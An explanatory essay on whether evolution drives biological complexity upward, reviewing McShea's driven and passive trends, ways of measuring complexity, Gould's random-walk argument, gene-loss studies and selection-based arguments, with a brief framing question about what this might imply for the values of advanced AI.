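# Whether evolution drives complexity upward, and what that implies about the values of advanced AI

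## What is in dispute, and what complexity means

The first organisms on Earth were almost certainly small and simple, and hardly any biologist denies that today's most complex organisms have many more kinds of parts than those first cells could have had. The dispute is over how the difference came about. One view is that something in evolution pushes living things towards greater complexity, so that most of them tend to gain parts over time. The other is that there is no such push, and that life began near the minimum complexity an organism needs to live, so as it branched it could spread only towards greater complexity. The argument is about two centuries old and continues today. In 2025 the geneticist Michael Lynch attacked the notion that natural selection makes complexity inevitable, according to *Michael Lynch takes apart two attempts to forge new evolutionary “laws”* (2025), a post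 on the blog Why Evolution Is True. *On the evolutionary dynamics of complexity and consciousness* (2026), a review of the field, presents the case that several mechanisms do tend to raise complexity.

Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) forecast that advanced AI will continue the rise of complexity, or that it will come to value complexity and therefore preserve living things. This leaves two questions: whether evolution pushes complexity upward, and whether the answer reveals anything about what an advanced AI will want. A yes to the first would not guarantee a yes to the second, because how organisms change over millions of years is not obviously evidence of what any agent wants. Both questions depend on a few words that people use loosely, especially "trend", "driven" and "complexity".

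### Trends in a branching tree

A lineage is a line of ancestors and descendants. A clade is an ancestor together with all its descendants. Mammals form a clade, and horses form a smaller one (a subclade) inside it. A single lineage can change in one direction, as when brain size increased between *Homo habilis* and *Homo sapiens*, but the claim that evolution raises complexity is about clades, up to and including all of life. Describing a whole clade requires a statistic, and a trend is a lasting directional change in that statistic.

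Whether complexity has increased in a clade can depend on which statistic one uses. Suppose ten lineages each have five kinds of cell, and many millions of years later nine still have five while the tenth has fifty. The maximum has risen tenfold and the mean has nearly doubled, from 5 to 9.5, but the minimum has not changed. The claim that complexity has increased in this clade is therefore true of the maximum and the mean, but it would mislead anyone who took it to describe a typical member.

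Real clades can mislead in the same way. Gregory (2008), in *Evolutionary Trends*, gives the example of body size in horses. Fossil horses stayed between roughly 10 and 50 kilograms from 55 million to 20 million years ago. After that, some branches grew, others stayed much the same size, and some shrank. Textbooks and museums nevertheless long presented this history as a steady increase in size from small ancestors to the modern animal. If the sole survivor had been one of the dwarf horses instead of the large modern genus *Equus*, hardly anyone would have noticed the trend.

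### Driven and passive

The standard terms for how trends arise come from the biologist Daniel McShea. In *Metazoan Complexity and Evolution*, a paper about multicellular animals, McShea (1996) calls a trend driven when lineages have a general bias that makes increases more common than decreases. A passive trend has no such bias. Gains and losses may be equally common, but a limit blocks change on one side. For complexity, that limit is the least an organism can have and still live. A clade that starts there can expand only upward, so its maximum complexity rises and raises the mean, while many lineages stay near the limit. Gregory compares a driven trend to iron filings that a magnet pulls one way, and a passive one to particles that diffuse out of a crowded corner.

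A driven trend need not be caused by natural selection, though people often assume it is. Selection can drive a trend: if larger individuals survive better and leave more young in most species of a clade, most lineages will evolve larger bodies. But a trend can also be driven by constraints, which are limits on the variations that can arise, whether from the way organisms develop or from physics. For example, if an animal has a row of identical legs, almost any change to individual legs will make them less alike, so variation tends towards more kinds of leg even before selection acts.

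A trend in complexity is passive if, away from the lower bound, the causes of change do not push most lineages in the same direction. The changes need not be random, since selection may lead a parasite to lose organs that its host makes unnecessary while a free-living relative gains new ones. The lower bound may be physical, because no organism can have fewer than one cell. Selection may also create the bound by eliminating every form below a certain complexity, and the trend would still be passive.

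Specialists can agree about the biology behind a trend and still disagree about whether to call it driven or passive. McShea (2005), in *The evolution of complexity without natural selection*, argues that an organism's parts should tend to become more different from one another as they accumulate variations, even without selection. Because this tendency should exist in all lineages, McShea calls any trend that results from it driven. The 2026 review describes the same mechanism but calls it passive because it works without selection.

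McShea's usage is more helpful because it distinguishes trends by what they let us predict. If a trend is driven, a lineage anywhere in the clade will probably keep gaining complexity as long as the bias lasts, whereas if it is passive, a lineage far from the lower bound is as likely to lose complexity as to gain it. McShea's example, which Gregory quotes, is intelligence in primates. If that trend was passive, the human lineage, which is far out at the high end, has no general tendency to become more intelligent, although people often assume that intelligence has risen and will therefore keep rising in humans. A past rise in complexity is enough on its own to predict a further rise only if the trend is driven.

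### Four things to count

"Complexity" is the hardest of the three words to define. Mathematicians can define the complexity of a string of symbols as the length of the shortest program that generates it, but McShea asks how anyone would find the shortest program for an actual rain forest. Other candidates include logical depth (the computing time that the shortest program for an object needs to produce it) and functional information (a measure of how rare it is for a configuration to perform a given function to at least a stated level). McShea settles for a narrow definition that a biologist can apply by counting, in which a system's complexity is the number of different kinds of parts or interactions in it, whatever their function. By this measure, a car is more complex than a raindrop. From here on, "complexity" has this meaning unless another measure is named.

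This narrow definition still covers four separate quantities, all of which a honeybee has. They differ in whether we count parts or interactions, and in whether we count kinds at one scale or levels of nesting.

One could measure a bee's complexity by counting its parts at a single scale, such as its kinds of cell or, at a larger scale, its wings, legs, antennae and other organs. McShea calls this nonhierarchical object complexity. One could instead count the different interactions that turn an egg into a bee, such as signals between tissues and the folding of cell sheets. This is nonhierarchical process complexity.

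The other two kinds of complexity come from nesting. A bee contains organs, which contain cells, which contain smaller structures called organelles. The number of such levels is the bee's hierarchical object complexity. Bees in a hive depend on one another but are less tightly bound than the parts of a body, so McShea proposes counting a loosely unified level like the colony as a fraction of a level. Development also has levels, but they are levels of command, as in an army where a general's order causes colonels to give more specific ones. Early events in the egg determine which end will be the head, these trigger events that divide the body into segments, and later events determine which segments bear legs. The number of links in this chain is the bee's hierarchical process complexity.

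These four numbers are logically independent. A heart and a liver are each one organ, but the heart has essentially one major interaction with the rest of the body and the liver has many. A trilobite, an extinct sea animal with a jointed shell, might have fewer kinds of parts than a human being but more kinds of interaction among them. McShea thinks there is no answer to which of the two is more complex overall, just as there is no answer to whether a balloon is bigger than a cannonball until someone specifies volume or mass. The four numbers may turn out to be correlated in practice, but only evidence could show that.

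Measured complexity also depends on the scale at which parts are counted. McShea and Brandon (2010), in *The Zero-Force Evolutionary Law*, point out that multicellular organisms can gain cell types while the cells themselves lose internal structures, so the organism becomes more complex as its cells become simpler. Neither scale is the uniquely correct one. It is also somewhat unclear what counts as a part. McShea concedes that no general procedure exists yet for deciding this and recommends judging by eye where the division into parts is obvious. That is reasonable, but it limits the comparisons anyone can make.

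### Why a wrecked car counts as complex

Most people balk at the absence of function in this definition. A demolished car has as many kinds of parts as a working one, perhaps more, so it counts as complex. So do a dead organism and a compost heap. McShea grants that many readers will think this misses the whole point of the word "complexity".

There are still good reasons to leave function out of the definition. Biologists often don't know what a feature is for, or whether it is for anything. For example, it may not matter that the human heart sits on the left or that a hand has five fingers. A measure that counted only functional parts would have to wait until thousands of such questions were answered. More important, function is part of what biologists want to explain. If "complex" already means "complex and well adapted", then selection favours complex organisms by definition, and no data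 can bear on whether it does. Brandon and McShea argue in *The Missing Two-Thirds of Evolutionary Theory* that complexity is a number, while adaptation is a relation between an organism and its environment. Red blood cells, for instance, are very well adapted to carrying oxygen but are not complex.

A third reason concerns human vanity. Some researchers look for the essence of complexity by asking what systems they already know to be highly capable, including human beings, have in common. McShea doesn't object to this as exploration, but a scale built this way will put humans at or near the top regardless of the fossil evidence. A measure fixed in advance at least leaves open the possibility that humans are not unusually complex.

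But most people who say complexity has risen mean something richer than a count. McShea and Brandon acknowledge this, distinguishing their own "pure" complexity from the "colloquial" kind, which also includes function, sophistication and integration. A finding about pure complexity may not apply to colloquial complexity. In *Evolution, Complexity, and Life History Theory*, Veit, Gascoigne and Salguero-Gómez (2025) argue that measures that apply equally well to living and nonliving things have no link to survival and reproduction, and so leave out what made biologists believe complexity had risen. They propose measuring the complexity of an organism's strategy for surviving and reproducing. On this measure, a salmon that breeds once and dies scores low, while the jellyfish *Turritopsis dohrnii*, which reproduces both sexually and asexually and can return from its mature stage to an immature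 one, scores high.

This is a fair point about relevance, but it partly undoes the separation McShea wanted between complexity and fitness. Veit and colleagues count only paths that contribute to fitness, so the two are no longer independent by definition, even if, as they say, a population can still score high on complexity and low on fitness. It seems better to keep both measures and say which is in use. The choice also matters to the forecasts about AI, because an agent that valued only pure complexity would have no reason to prefer a living animal to a dead one with the same parts.

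### More advanced, more DNA?

The size of an organism's genome, its complete set of DNA, is not the measure of complexity that biologists once hoped for. They assumed that "advanced" organisms such as humans were more complex, and expected greater complexity to require more DNA. The human genome has about 3.2 billion base pairs, the units that make up a strand of DNA. *A 160 Gbp fork fern genome shatters size record for eukaryotes* (2024) reports 160.45 billion in *Tmesipteris oblanceolata*, a small fern from New Caledonia, which is over 50 times the human figure. The largest known animal genome belongs to the marbled lungfish and has about 130 billion, according to Scientific American's *Tiny Fern Has World’s Largest Genome*.

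The genomes of the 561 species in *Evolution of genome space occupation in ferns* run from 234 million base pairs to about 147 billion, a 630-fold range, and their mean is nearly four times the human figure. Even if ferns are complex in some hidden way, it is implausible that one fern is six hundred times as complex as another, as a ranking by genome size would imply.

Biologists named this mismatch the C-value paradox, after "C-value", their term for the amount of DNA in a genome. McShea replies that it is not a paradox for complexity, because DNA is part of what generates an organism, and a simple product can have a complicated recipe. Mayonnaise, for example, is uniform at ordinary scales but easy to get wrong. In addition, much of the information that guides development lies outside the DNA, in the rest of the cell. McShea also cautions that lungfish may really be complex in some respect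 that nobody has yet identified, and that the human sense of who is "advanced" may be what needs correcting. Tenaillon, Silander and colleagues (2007), in *Quantifying Organismal Complexity using a Population Genetic Approach*, note that other measures, such as counts of genes, cell types and metabolic processes, are often inconsistent with one another too.

### An old consensus

People believed that evolution increases complexity long before anyone tried to measure it. Jean-Baptiste Lamarck held in 1809 that life keeps arising by spontaneous generation and that, as the encyclopedia article *Evolutionary Theory* puts it, an "inner tendency" drives each lineage from simple beginnings towards complexity and perfection. Darwin was more guarded. He wrote in a notebook of the late 1830s that simple animals have "no necessary tendency" to become complicated, though perhaps all had done so as the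 advance of others changed their circumstances. Herbert Spencer thought that uniform things are unstable because different accidents affect their parts and make them increasingly different. By the middle of the twentieth century, Bernhard Rensch was arguing that selection favours organisms with more parts because they can divide the labour among them and so work more efficiently. McShea counts these four and many others in a near consensus, but finds no solid empirical support for any of their explanations. Scepticism came late, from George Williams in 1966, Richard Lewontin in 1968 and Stephen Jay Gould in 1985. Gould went on to attack the idea of evolutionary progress as a cultural value presented as science. The sceptics suspected that biologists had kept the old ladder of nature, with humans at the top, and changed the label from "perfection" to "complexity".

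McShea's best evidence for that suspicion is a list that the botanist G. Ledyard Stebbins published in 1969. It runs from self-replicating molecules through single cells, organisms with tissues, and organisms with limbs and nervous systems to human beings. The early steps are steps in nesting, since the molecules sit inside the cells. But organisms with tissues do not sit inside organisms with nervous systems, so the standard must have changed by that point, and Stebbins does not say what it changed to. The only thing that plainly increases at every step is resemblance to us. The claim that evolution increases complexity likewise means very little, and can't be tested against fossils, until someone names the measure and says whether its mean, maximum or minimum is supposed to rise.

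## The case against a general drive: spread from a lower limit, and frequent loss

The maximum complexity of life has risen. Miconi (2008), in *Evolution and Complexity*, knew of no serious author who denied this, not even Stephen Jay Gould, whom other writers have cited as denying it. Gould accepted that the most complex creature has tended to become more elaborate over time. But he and like-minded biologists deny that a general upward push is needed to explain this. They argue that the maximum would rise anyway as life spread out from a simple start, and that lineages lose parts and genes too often for such a push to be credible.

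### A drunkard and a wall

Others made the argument about spreading before Gould. John Maynard Smith pointed out in 1970 that if the first organisms were very simple, their descendants could hardly become simpler. In 1973 the palaeontologist Steven Stanley made a similar point about body size: clades tend to begin with small species, so their largest members get larger as they diversify. Gould took up the idea in 1988 and made it famous in *Full House* (1996), where he illustrated it with a drunkard staggering between the wall of a bar and a gutter. Each stagger is as likely to go towards the wall as towards the gutter, but the drunkard can't pass through the wall, so he eventually falls into the gutter even though nothing pulls him that way. The wall represents the lower limit on life's complexity, and distance from the wall represents complexity.

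Suppose a lineage starts at the lower limit, zero, and at each step gains or loses one part with equal probability, except that at zero it can only gain. Its distance from the limit then behaves like an ordinary random walk's distance from its starting point, regardless of direction. After *n* steps, an ordinary walk's position has a roughly normal distribution with a standard deviation of √*n*, so the average distance is about √(2*n*/π). That is about 8 parts after 100 steps and about 80 after 10,000. The average distance grows only tenfold over a hundred times as many steps because most gains and losses cancel.

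Of 1,000 independent lineages like this, about 80 are at the wall after 100 steps and about 8 after 10,000 steps. The mean rises tenfold between those two points, but the minimum stays the same.

The maximum behaves differently because it depends on how many lineages there are. After 100 steps, a single lineage is on average 8 parts from the wall, but the most distant of ten lineages averages about 19 parts and the most distant of 1,000 about 34. A long run of gains is unlikely in any one lineage, but more lineages make it more likely that at least one will have such a run. So the maximum rises with both time and the number of lineages. The maximum for real lineages is somewhat lower than these figures because they share much of their history and therefore vary less than independent ones. Extinction can also remove the most complex lineage, but neither effect means that an upward push is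 needed to explain the rise.

Maximum complexity would rise even without a lower limit, because lineages would spread in both directions. The minimum would fall as fast as the maximum rose, and the mean would stay the same. Jablonski (2017), in *Approaches to Macroevolution*, credits Gould with stressing how easily people mistake this spread for a trend when they look only at the maximum. With a lower limit, the mean rises as well.

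A lineage with a slight upward bias might gain a part 55% of the time and lose one 45% of the time, for an average gain of a tenth of a part per step. After 100 steps, the bias has added 10 parts, about as much as the effect of random wandering, so it would be hard to detect. After 10,000 steps, it has added 1,000 parts, far more than the effect of wandering. Nearly all the biased lineages are then within 300 parts of 1,000, and none are near the lower limit. Even a bias too weak to notice in any one lineage would therefore eliminate the simple ones if it acted on every lineage for long enough. This is why biologists test for a drive by checking whether the minimum rises.

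Nobody knows how many steps real lineages have taken or how large the steps were, so we can't match these numbers to dates. But they do show that a rise in maximum complexity is very poor evidence of a drive.

### Still mostly bacteria

Bacteria, at the simple end of the range, have clearly not given way to more complex organisms. Gould wrote that they "are—and always have been—the dominant forms of life on Earth" by any fair criterion. Miconi supports this by pointing out that prokaryotes (bacteria and archaea, whose cells have no nucleus) are older, more numerous and more diverse than all other organisms, and live in more kinds of environment. Miconi also uses total mass as a criterion, but the claim fails on that one. Yinon Bar-On, Rob Phillips and Ron Milo estimated in 2018 that plants hold about 80% of the carbon in living things.

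Charles Darwin asked in *On the Origin of Species* why so many of the lowest forms still exist if all organisms tend to rise. Lamarck could reply that spontaneous generation keeps producing new ones. Darwin answered that an intestinal worm or an earthworm would gain nothing from being highly organised, so selection would leave it much as it was.

Miconi finds the same pattern within smaller groups. Arthropods, such as insects and crabs, are far more numerous and diverse than vertebrates and their relatives. Among primates, macaques are widespread, while many great apes are close to extinction. If complexity were generally an advantage, we would expect the more complex members of a group to be more successful, but there is no sign that they usually are.

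This evidence is good against a strong drive that acts on all life, but weaker against a more limited one. Small organisms would outnumber large ones with or without a drive, because the planet has room for far more bacteria than elephants. If the structure of a bacterial cell prevents it from gaining many parts, bacteria would also stay simple even if a drive acted on everything else. A drive confined to animals, for example, would leave bacteria as simple and numerous as Gould found them.

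Body size has a better fossil record than complexity, and at least one large clade fits the passive model well. The mean body size of mammals has increased, and Jablonski judges that diffusion away from a lower limit explains this best. Some mammals became as large as elephants and sperm whales, but the most common size today is only about 100 grams. A second peak, at around 30 kilograms, might be a real optimum toward which particular clades evolve, so a passive trend in a large clade can contain driven trends in smaller ones. Jablonski also describes a comparison of the two main groups of hoofed mammals in Europe and North America, which shows that similar outcomes can have different causes even in closely comparable groups. Maximum size rose overall, but in different ways in different places, and generally without a tendency for individual lineages to grow.

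### What selection does in a passive trend

A passive trend can still involve natural selection. Miconi argues that selection is essential to the rise in maximum complexity, even though it does not generally favor complexity.

Miconi's measure, functional complexity, counts the parts of a system and the differences between them, but only where the parts work together to produce a result they would not produce if they behaved differently. A wrecked car has no functional complexity as a car, however many kinds of parts it has.

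Miconi first rejects the assumption that selection should favour complexity in most lineages, because it overlooks the advantages of simplicity. An arms race between a host and a parasite, for instance, need not make both more complex, though people often expect it to. A simple opponent can defeat a complex one by exploiting a weak point, as researchers who evolve competing computer programs have often found. Miconi also disputes the argument that organisms need varied internal responses to match the variety of threats around them. Beetles are simpler than chimpanzees, yet there seem to be few conditions that chimpanzees can survive and beetles can't. An organism may also deal with a change in its environment by no longer depending on whatever has changed, as when a meat-eating lineage turns to plants. Even Richard Dawkins, who disagreed with Gould about evolutionary progress, saw no reason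 to expect most lineages to become more complex.

To explain how complexity reached such heights if selection doesn't generally favour it, Miconi first considers a process without selection that assembles designs at random and regularly discards old ones. Working designs with many parts are extremely rare among all possible arrangements of parts, so this process would hardly ever find one and would soon lose any it found. Maximum complexity would usually stay low, with occasional spikes.

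Selection changes this because it preserves designs that work and uses them as starting points. A slightly altered clock is far more likely to work than a random heap of gears. Complex designs can therefore persist, and some of their variants will be more complex still. But selection also restricts the search, which is why Miconi calls evolution a double-edged sword. A population can reach only designs close to the ones it already has, and if all the nearby designs are worse, it stays where it is. It might never get past such an obstacle, though random search eventually would.

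Miconi gives three conditions for a sustained rise in maximum complexity:

1. Adaptive designs of unlimited complexity must exist among those that the system can generate.
2. The search must not impose a fixed ceiling on complexity.
3. At any time, there must be more possible jumps to successful designs at least as complex as the current maximum than to designs that would make the starting points of those jumps unsuccessful.

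The third condition, which is the most important, requires complex organisms to survive long enough to produce more complex descendants. It does not require gains to outnumber losses, so the trend remains passive. The condition may stop holding at any time, for example if a simple and extremely efficient competitor appears.

This condition seems hard to test on real organisms, because nobody can list the possible jumps, and one could say after any rise that the condition must have held. Still, the argument corrects part of Gould's image. A drunkard always has pavement to stagger onto, but a lineage can move away from the wall only if workable designs are within reach. Miconi noted in 2008 that artificial evolution on computers had produced nothing like the growth of complexity in nature. If spreading from a wall were enough by itself, that growth should have been easy to reproduce.

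### How organisms lose parts

If complexity changes without a bias in either direction, losses have to be about as common as gains. Examples of loss are easy to find. Dwarf rotifers, which are microscopic animals, have replaced their gut with small food-carrying sacs and have fewer cell types than their larger relatives. Dust mites have lost their stomachs and have to eat the same piece of food several times. Whales have only small remnants of their pelvis and hind legs, and many cave animals have lost their eyes.

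The most extreme case Miconi describes is contagious cancer. In dogs and Tasmanian devils, some tumour cells can now spread between animals by contact. The cells in different victims are genetically similar to one another but different from their hosts, so each cancer is a separate lineage. Each lineage descends from a mammal with many kinds of cell, tissue and organ, but now consists of single-celled parasites. The dog lineage has survived for at least several centuries.

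Loss can also happen repeatedly within one group. Stomata are the pores through which plants take in carbon dioxide and release water. Kunz, Baştürk and colleagues (2026) report in *Can Repeated Reductive Genome Evolution Across Archaeplastida Explain Volatility in Traits?* that mosses have lost them at least 63 separate times. Maureen O'Malley, Jeremy Wideman and Iñaki Ruiz-Trillo argued in 2016 that such simplification is common across the tree of life, and that accounts of large-scale evolution should include it alongside the growth of complexity.

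But examples can't show whether losses are more common than gains, since it would be just as easy to list as many gains. Miconi's examples of gains include the eye and the sonar of bats. Comparing the rates requires counting both gains and losses over the same evolutionary tree, which genomes make possible.

### Short bursts and long declines

Wolf and Koonin (2013) go further than Gould. In *Genome reduction as the dominant mode of evolution*, they argue that most lineages spend most of their time losing genes. They measure complexity by the number of genes an organism shares with relatives at a chosen evolutionary distance, which counts parts of the genome rather than of the body.

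Researchers sort the genes of living species into groups, each descended from one ancestral gene, and record which species have each group. They then work back through the family tree to find the gains and losses that best explain the pattern. Some choose the history with the fewest events, while others estimate the probabilities of gain and loss and choose the most likely history.

The archaea provide Wolf and Koonin's best evidence because nearly all of them are free-living, so parasitism cannot explain their losses. In a reconstruction from 120 archaeal genomes, their last common ancestor had about 2,500 genes, more than most archaea have today. Each major branch began with a net gain of genes, and substantial loss nearly always followed. The exceptions are two groups that acquired many genes from bacteria. The *Lactobacillales*, bacteria that live on animals and plants, descend from an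 organism with about 3,000 genes and now have roughly 1,300 to 1,800. Eukaryotes, organisms whose cells have nuclei, show the same pattern in their introns, stretches of DNA that interrupt genes. The earliest eukaryotes seem to have had more introns per gene than most living species do.

Wolf and Koonin propose that genomes evolve in two phases. When a major group originates, its genomes gain genes in a short burst, by duplicating existing genes and acquiring new ones from other organisms. A much longer phase of gradual loss follows, at a fairly steady rate. Wolf and Koonin allow for exceptions, including the long rise in genome complexity among vertebrates, and say that the data were too sparse to estimate accurately how much gain and loss had contributed in different groups.

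Their title is easy to misread, because reduction can take up most of a lineage's history even if the lineage gains more genes than it loses. Suppose a lineage with 2,000 genes gains 3,000 in ten million years and then loses 2,000 over the next hundred million. It has spent ten-elevenths of that time shrinking, but it ends with 50% more genes than it started with.

### A bacterium moves into a cell

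*Rickettsia*, the group of bacteria that includes the cause of typhus, descends from free-living bacteria but can live only inside other organisms' cells. Wolf and Koonin explain how such a parasite loses most of its genes.

A free-living bacterium has to make many of the molecules it needs. Inside a host cell, many of these are already available, so a mutation that breaks the gene for making one of them does little harm. Parasites that live inside cells also have small populations, where selection is weak and chance has more influence on which mutations spread. They are cut off from other bacteria that could supply a working copy of the gene, so the loss is usually permanent. Because deletions of DNA tend to be more common than insertions, the broken gene eventually disappears. Sometimes one loss leads to others. If a chain of chemical reactions needs five genes and one fails, the other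 four are no longer useful, so selection stops preserving them.

Bacteria that become confined to host cells can lose up to 95% of their genes, and some now have only 150 to 200. A bacterium whose host depends on it has to keep the genes for whatever it supplies, which limits the loss. Parasites also gain some genes that help them exploit their hosts, but these gains offset little of the loss.

Selection apparently did not favour most of these losses. If it had favoured a compact genome, we would expect the gaps between genes to shrink and broken genes to vanish quickly, but in these bacteria broken genes persist for a long time. By contrast, strong selection does seem to have produced small, compact genomes in some very successful free-living marine bacteria, such as *Prochlorococcus* and *Pelagibacter*, probably because a small genome takes less time and fewer resources to copy.

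The advantage of a short genome is clearest in test-tube evolution, where molecules of RNA, a relative of DNA, compete to be copied. *Emergence and diversification of a host-parasite RNA ecosystem through Darwinian evolution* (2020) reports that earlier experiments favoured shorter molecules, but its own experiment had a different result. It began with RNA molecules that replicated using an enzyme they encoded, and short parasitic molecules appeared that used the enzyme without encoding it. The hosts then evolved so that the enzyme recognised a sequence the parasites lacked. After 94 rounds, the parasites included longer ones that had kept part of that sequence. So selection can also lengthen a parasite's genome if its host changes in the right way.

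Whether a merger of two organisms counts as loss depends on whether we consider one partner or the combined organism. Mitochondria, the structures that supply our cells with energy, descend from a bacterium with several thousand genes, and in animals they retain 13 of them. Hundreds of the others moved to the cell's nucleus. The bacterium became much simpler, but the combined cell was more complex than either of its ancestors.

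### Why frequent loss is not a drunkard's walk

Gould's drunkard takes equal steps in both directions and never leaps. People often present genome reduction as support for Gould. Paps and Guijarro-Clarke, writing for a general audience about their own research on gene loss, say that it confirms his picture, but they describe early animals making a large leap in complexity, after which some lineages became simpler and others more complex.

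In the unbiased walk, a lineage far from the wall is as likely to gain a part next as to lose one. If Wolf and Koonin are right, it will probably lose one. Suppose a lineage has a 90% chance of losing one gene at each step and a 10% chance of gaining nine. Its average change is zero, as in the unbiased walk, but about 90% of such lineages are shrinking at any given step. They also spread out about three times as fast as lineages that take single steps, because their rare gains are so large. The maximum in a clade can therefore rise quickly while most of its members are losing genes.

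If the tenth step adds only five genes, the average change is a loss of 0.4 per step, and lineages keep falling back towards the lower limit. The most complex lineages at any time will be those that have recently had an unusual run of bursts. Once the clade has settled into this pattern, the maximum will rise further mainly if the number of lineages grows. Both versions fit the description "short gains and long losses", so we can't tell from that description whether genomes grow or shrink on average. That depends on the size of the bursts, which is harder to estimate than the time spent in each phase.

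This also exposes an ambiguity in McShea's definition of a driven trend, which compares only how common increases and decreases are. A clade in which decreases are more common but increases are larger is biased toward decrease by frequency and possibly toward increase by size. It seems wrong to call its growth driven, since most lineages are shrinking, but the growth isn't diffusion in Gould's sense either.

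### Counting losses in animals

The first counts of gene loss in animals covered few species. *Eleven ancestral gene families lost in mammals and vertebrates* (2006) cites an estimate that, since their common ancestor, the human lineage had lost 158 gene families and the fruit fly lineage had lost 480. A gene family is a set of genes similar enough to have come from one ancestral gene.

Later samples are much larger. Guijarro-Clarke, Holland and Paps (2020), in *Widespread patterns of gene loss in the evolution of the animal kingdom*, compared 102 genomes with more than 2.6 million protein sequences. They found extensive gene loss, along with many new genes, in two of the largest divisions of animals, the Ecdysozoa (which include insects and roundworms) and the deuterostomes (which include starfish and vertebrates). In a third division, which includes snails and earthworms, gains and losses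 roughly balanced.

Domazet-Lošo, Široki and colleagues (2024), in *Macroevolutionary dynamics of gene family gain and loss along multicellular eukaryotic lineages*, used 667 genomes to trace the ancestry of 352 eukaryotic species back to the beginnings of cellular life. In the animal and fungal lineages, the number of gene families rises steeply, peaks and then declines towards the present. Plants have two such peaks. For the human lineage, the peak falls between the first eukaryotes and the first animals with left and right sides, depending on how similar two proteins must be to count as members of one family. Gains tended to involve genes with related functions, while losses were scattered more randomly across functions, which fits Wolf and Koonin's suggestion that much of the loss is neutral.

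By this measure, the first animals with left and right sides were more complex than human beings. This is less surprising given that the measure ignores duplication. When a gene duplicates and the copy takes on a slightly different function, the organism gains a working part, but the number of gene families stays the same. Counts that include duplicates can give very different results. *Tracing animal genomic evolution with the chromosomal-level assembly of the freshwater sponge* (2020) reports that each sponge species examined had gained more than 12,000 genes since it split from its nearest relatives in the sample, many of them duplicates.

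Some lineages also gain more families than they lose. *Divergent genomic trajectories predate the origin of animals and fungi* reports that, after the two kingdoms' lines split from their common ancestor, the line that led to animals accumulated genes that would later matter for multicellular life, while the line that led to fungi had net losses in most categories of function. In malaria-carrying mosquitoes and their relatives, *Genome content analysis yields new insights* (2017) counts 531 gains of protein families and 28 losses. But this count includes only families gained or lost at a single point in the tree, so it leaves out any family that several branches lost independently.

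### Losses that never happened

Some of the apparent losses are errors. As two copies of a gene evolve separately, they can become so different that a computer program can no longer detect that they are related. The program then reports that one species has lost the gene and perhaps that another has gained a new one.

Natsidis, Kapli and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic errors in orthology inference and their effects on evolutionary analyses*, measured this effect by simulating evolution in which no genes were gained or lost. They gave 57 imaginary species the family tree of 57 real animals and the same 5,000 genes. A widely used program should have sorted the genes into 5,000 groups of 57. It did so when the genes evolved slowly, but found as many as 250,000 groups when they evolved fastest. In one simulation with an intermediate error rate, Natsidis and colleagues counted the false losses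 at each branching point of the tree. These counts correlated strongly with the losses inferred from real genomes (a rank correlation of 0.746, where 1 would mean identical rankings). Flatworms, roundworms and tardigrades, where Guijarro-Clarke and colleagues found some of the heaviest losses, are also among the fastest-evolving animals.

This is a serious problem for any ranking of animal groups by how much they have lost. The correlation concerns where losses appear in the tree, not how many there are, so it does not show that most of the losses are false. In the simulation used for the comparison, genes also evolved at more than seven times the baseline rate. Natsidis and colleagues accept that some of the signal in the real data must be genuine, but say that its size is hard to estimate. Domazet-Lošo and colleagues found the same rise and fall with several settings and two ways of grouping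 genes, which is reassuring, but all of their methods depend on recognising similar sequences. The evidence for extreme reductions in parasites is much safer, because a bacterium with 200 genes in total can't contain thousands of unrecognised ones.

Estimates of gene loss also depend on the statistical model. *Robustness of birth-death and gain models for inferring evolutionary events* (2014) compares four models of how gene families grow and shrink. All four estimate that the chicken's genome shrank. For the fly, the two simpler models estimate substantial losses, while the two more complex ones estimate a net gain from the same data.

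Researchers can also overestimate how many genes an ancestor had. If they assume that organisms inherit genes only from their parents, they must conclude that a gene found in a few scattered species was present in the common ancestor and lost everywhere else. Applied to thousands of genes, this reasoning gives the ancestor nearly all of them, which biologists call the "Genome of Eden" problem. Kunz and colleagues illustrate it with the chemical pathway that land plants use to make the building blocks of wood. Pooling the genes of all the algae most closely related to land plants would suggest that their common ancestor had an almost complete pathway, though none of those algae living today has the full set. There is growing evidence that the gene for the pathway's first step came from another organism, in which case some of the supposed losses never happened.

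Kunz and colleagues nevertheless conclude that repeated shrinkage is real and important, and their best case is the red algae. The ancestor of this group lost about a quarter of its genes, including those for swimming with a flagellum. One branch lost still more and now consists of single-celled algae that live in hot places. The other produced thousands of species, including large seaweeds with life cycles more elaborate than those of most eukaryotes. This second branch did not recover the lost genes, but it expanded some of the gene families it still had and evolved new genes. A lineage can therefore lose genes over a long period and later gain more kinds of cell, tissue and life stage, so gene counts alone cannot rule out a drive toward more complex bodies.

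## The case that natural selection drives complexity upward

In Gould's analogy, the drunkard moves away from the wall although nothing pulls him. Many biologists think that selection does favour complexity, because an additional kind of part often helps an organism survive and reproduce. They disagree about where the advantage comes from, and some of their proposals would explain much more than others.

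### Specialists and large bodies

John Tyler Bonner, like Rensch, argued that selection keeps adding parts because they can divide the labour, as Yaeger (2009) notes in *How evolution guides complexity*. The green alga *Volvox carteri*, for example, has about 2,000 small cells that swim and about 16 large ones that reproduce. Its single-celled relatives have trouble doing both jobs at once, because a cell can't keep its flagella beating for long while it divides.

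Specialising doesn't always help, however. Suppose a colony has two cells, and its success equals its total swimming multiplied by its total reproduction. A cell that puts all its effort into one task produces 1 unit, so two specialists, one for each task, score 1. If half the effort yields only a quarter of a unit, two generalists produce 0.5 units of each and score 0.25. But if half the effort yields 0.7 units, the generalists produce 1.4 units of each and score about 2. So the argument works only for tasks in which doubling a cell's effort more than doubles its output. It also doesn't explain why further parts would evolve once every such task has its specialist.

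Bonner added an argument about size in *The Evolution of Complexity by Means of Natural Selection* (1988). An organism larger than all its neighbours has few competitors for what it can reach and few predators that can swallow it, so there is always an opening at the top of the size range. Larger bodies also need new parts. If an animal doubles in length and keeps its shape, its surface grows fourfold and its volume eightfold, so each gram of tissue has half as much surface through which to absorb oxygen. A tiny worm can breathe through its skin, but a large active animal needs gills or lungs and a heart. Larger organisms do tend to have more kinds of cell. But this drives complexity upward only if lineages generally evolve larger bodies, and in mammals, at least, the rise in mean size looks passive.

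### How species make room for one another

In 1969, C. H. Waddington argued that as species multiply, the niches around them become more complex, and more complex organisms evolve to fill them. In a forest, for example, trees provide leaves to eat and bark to hide under, insects evolve to use both, and the insects are food for birds that can find and catch them. Each new species is part of the others' environment, so the process reinforces itself. Andrew Knoll and Richard Bambach extended the idea in 2000, describing the history of life as an expansion into ever more ways of living.

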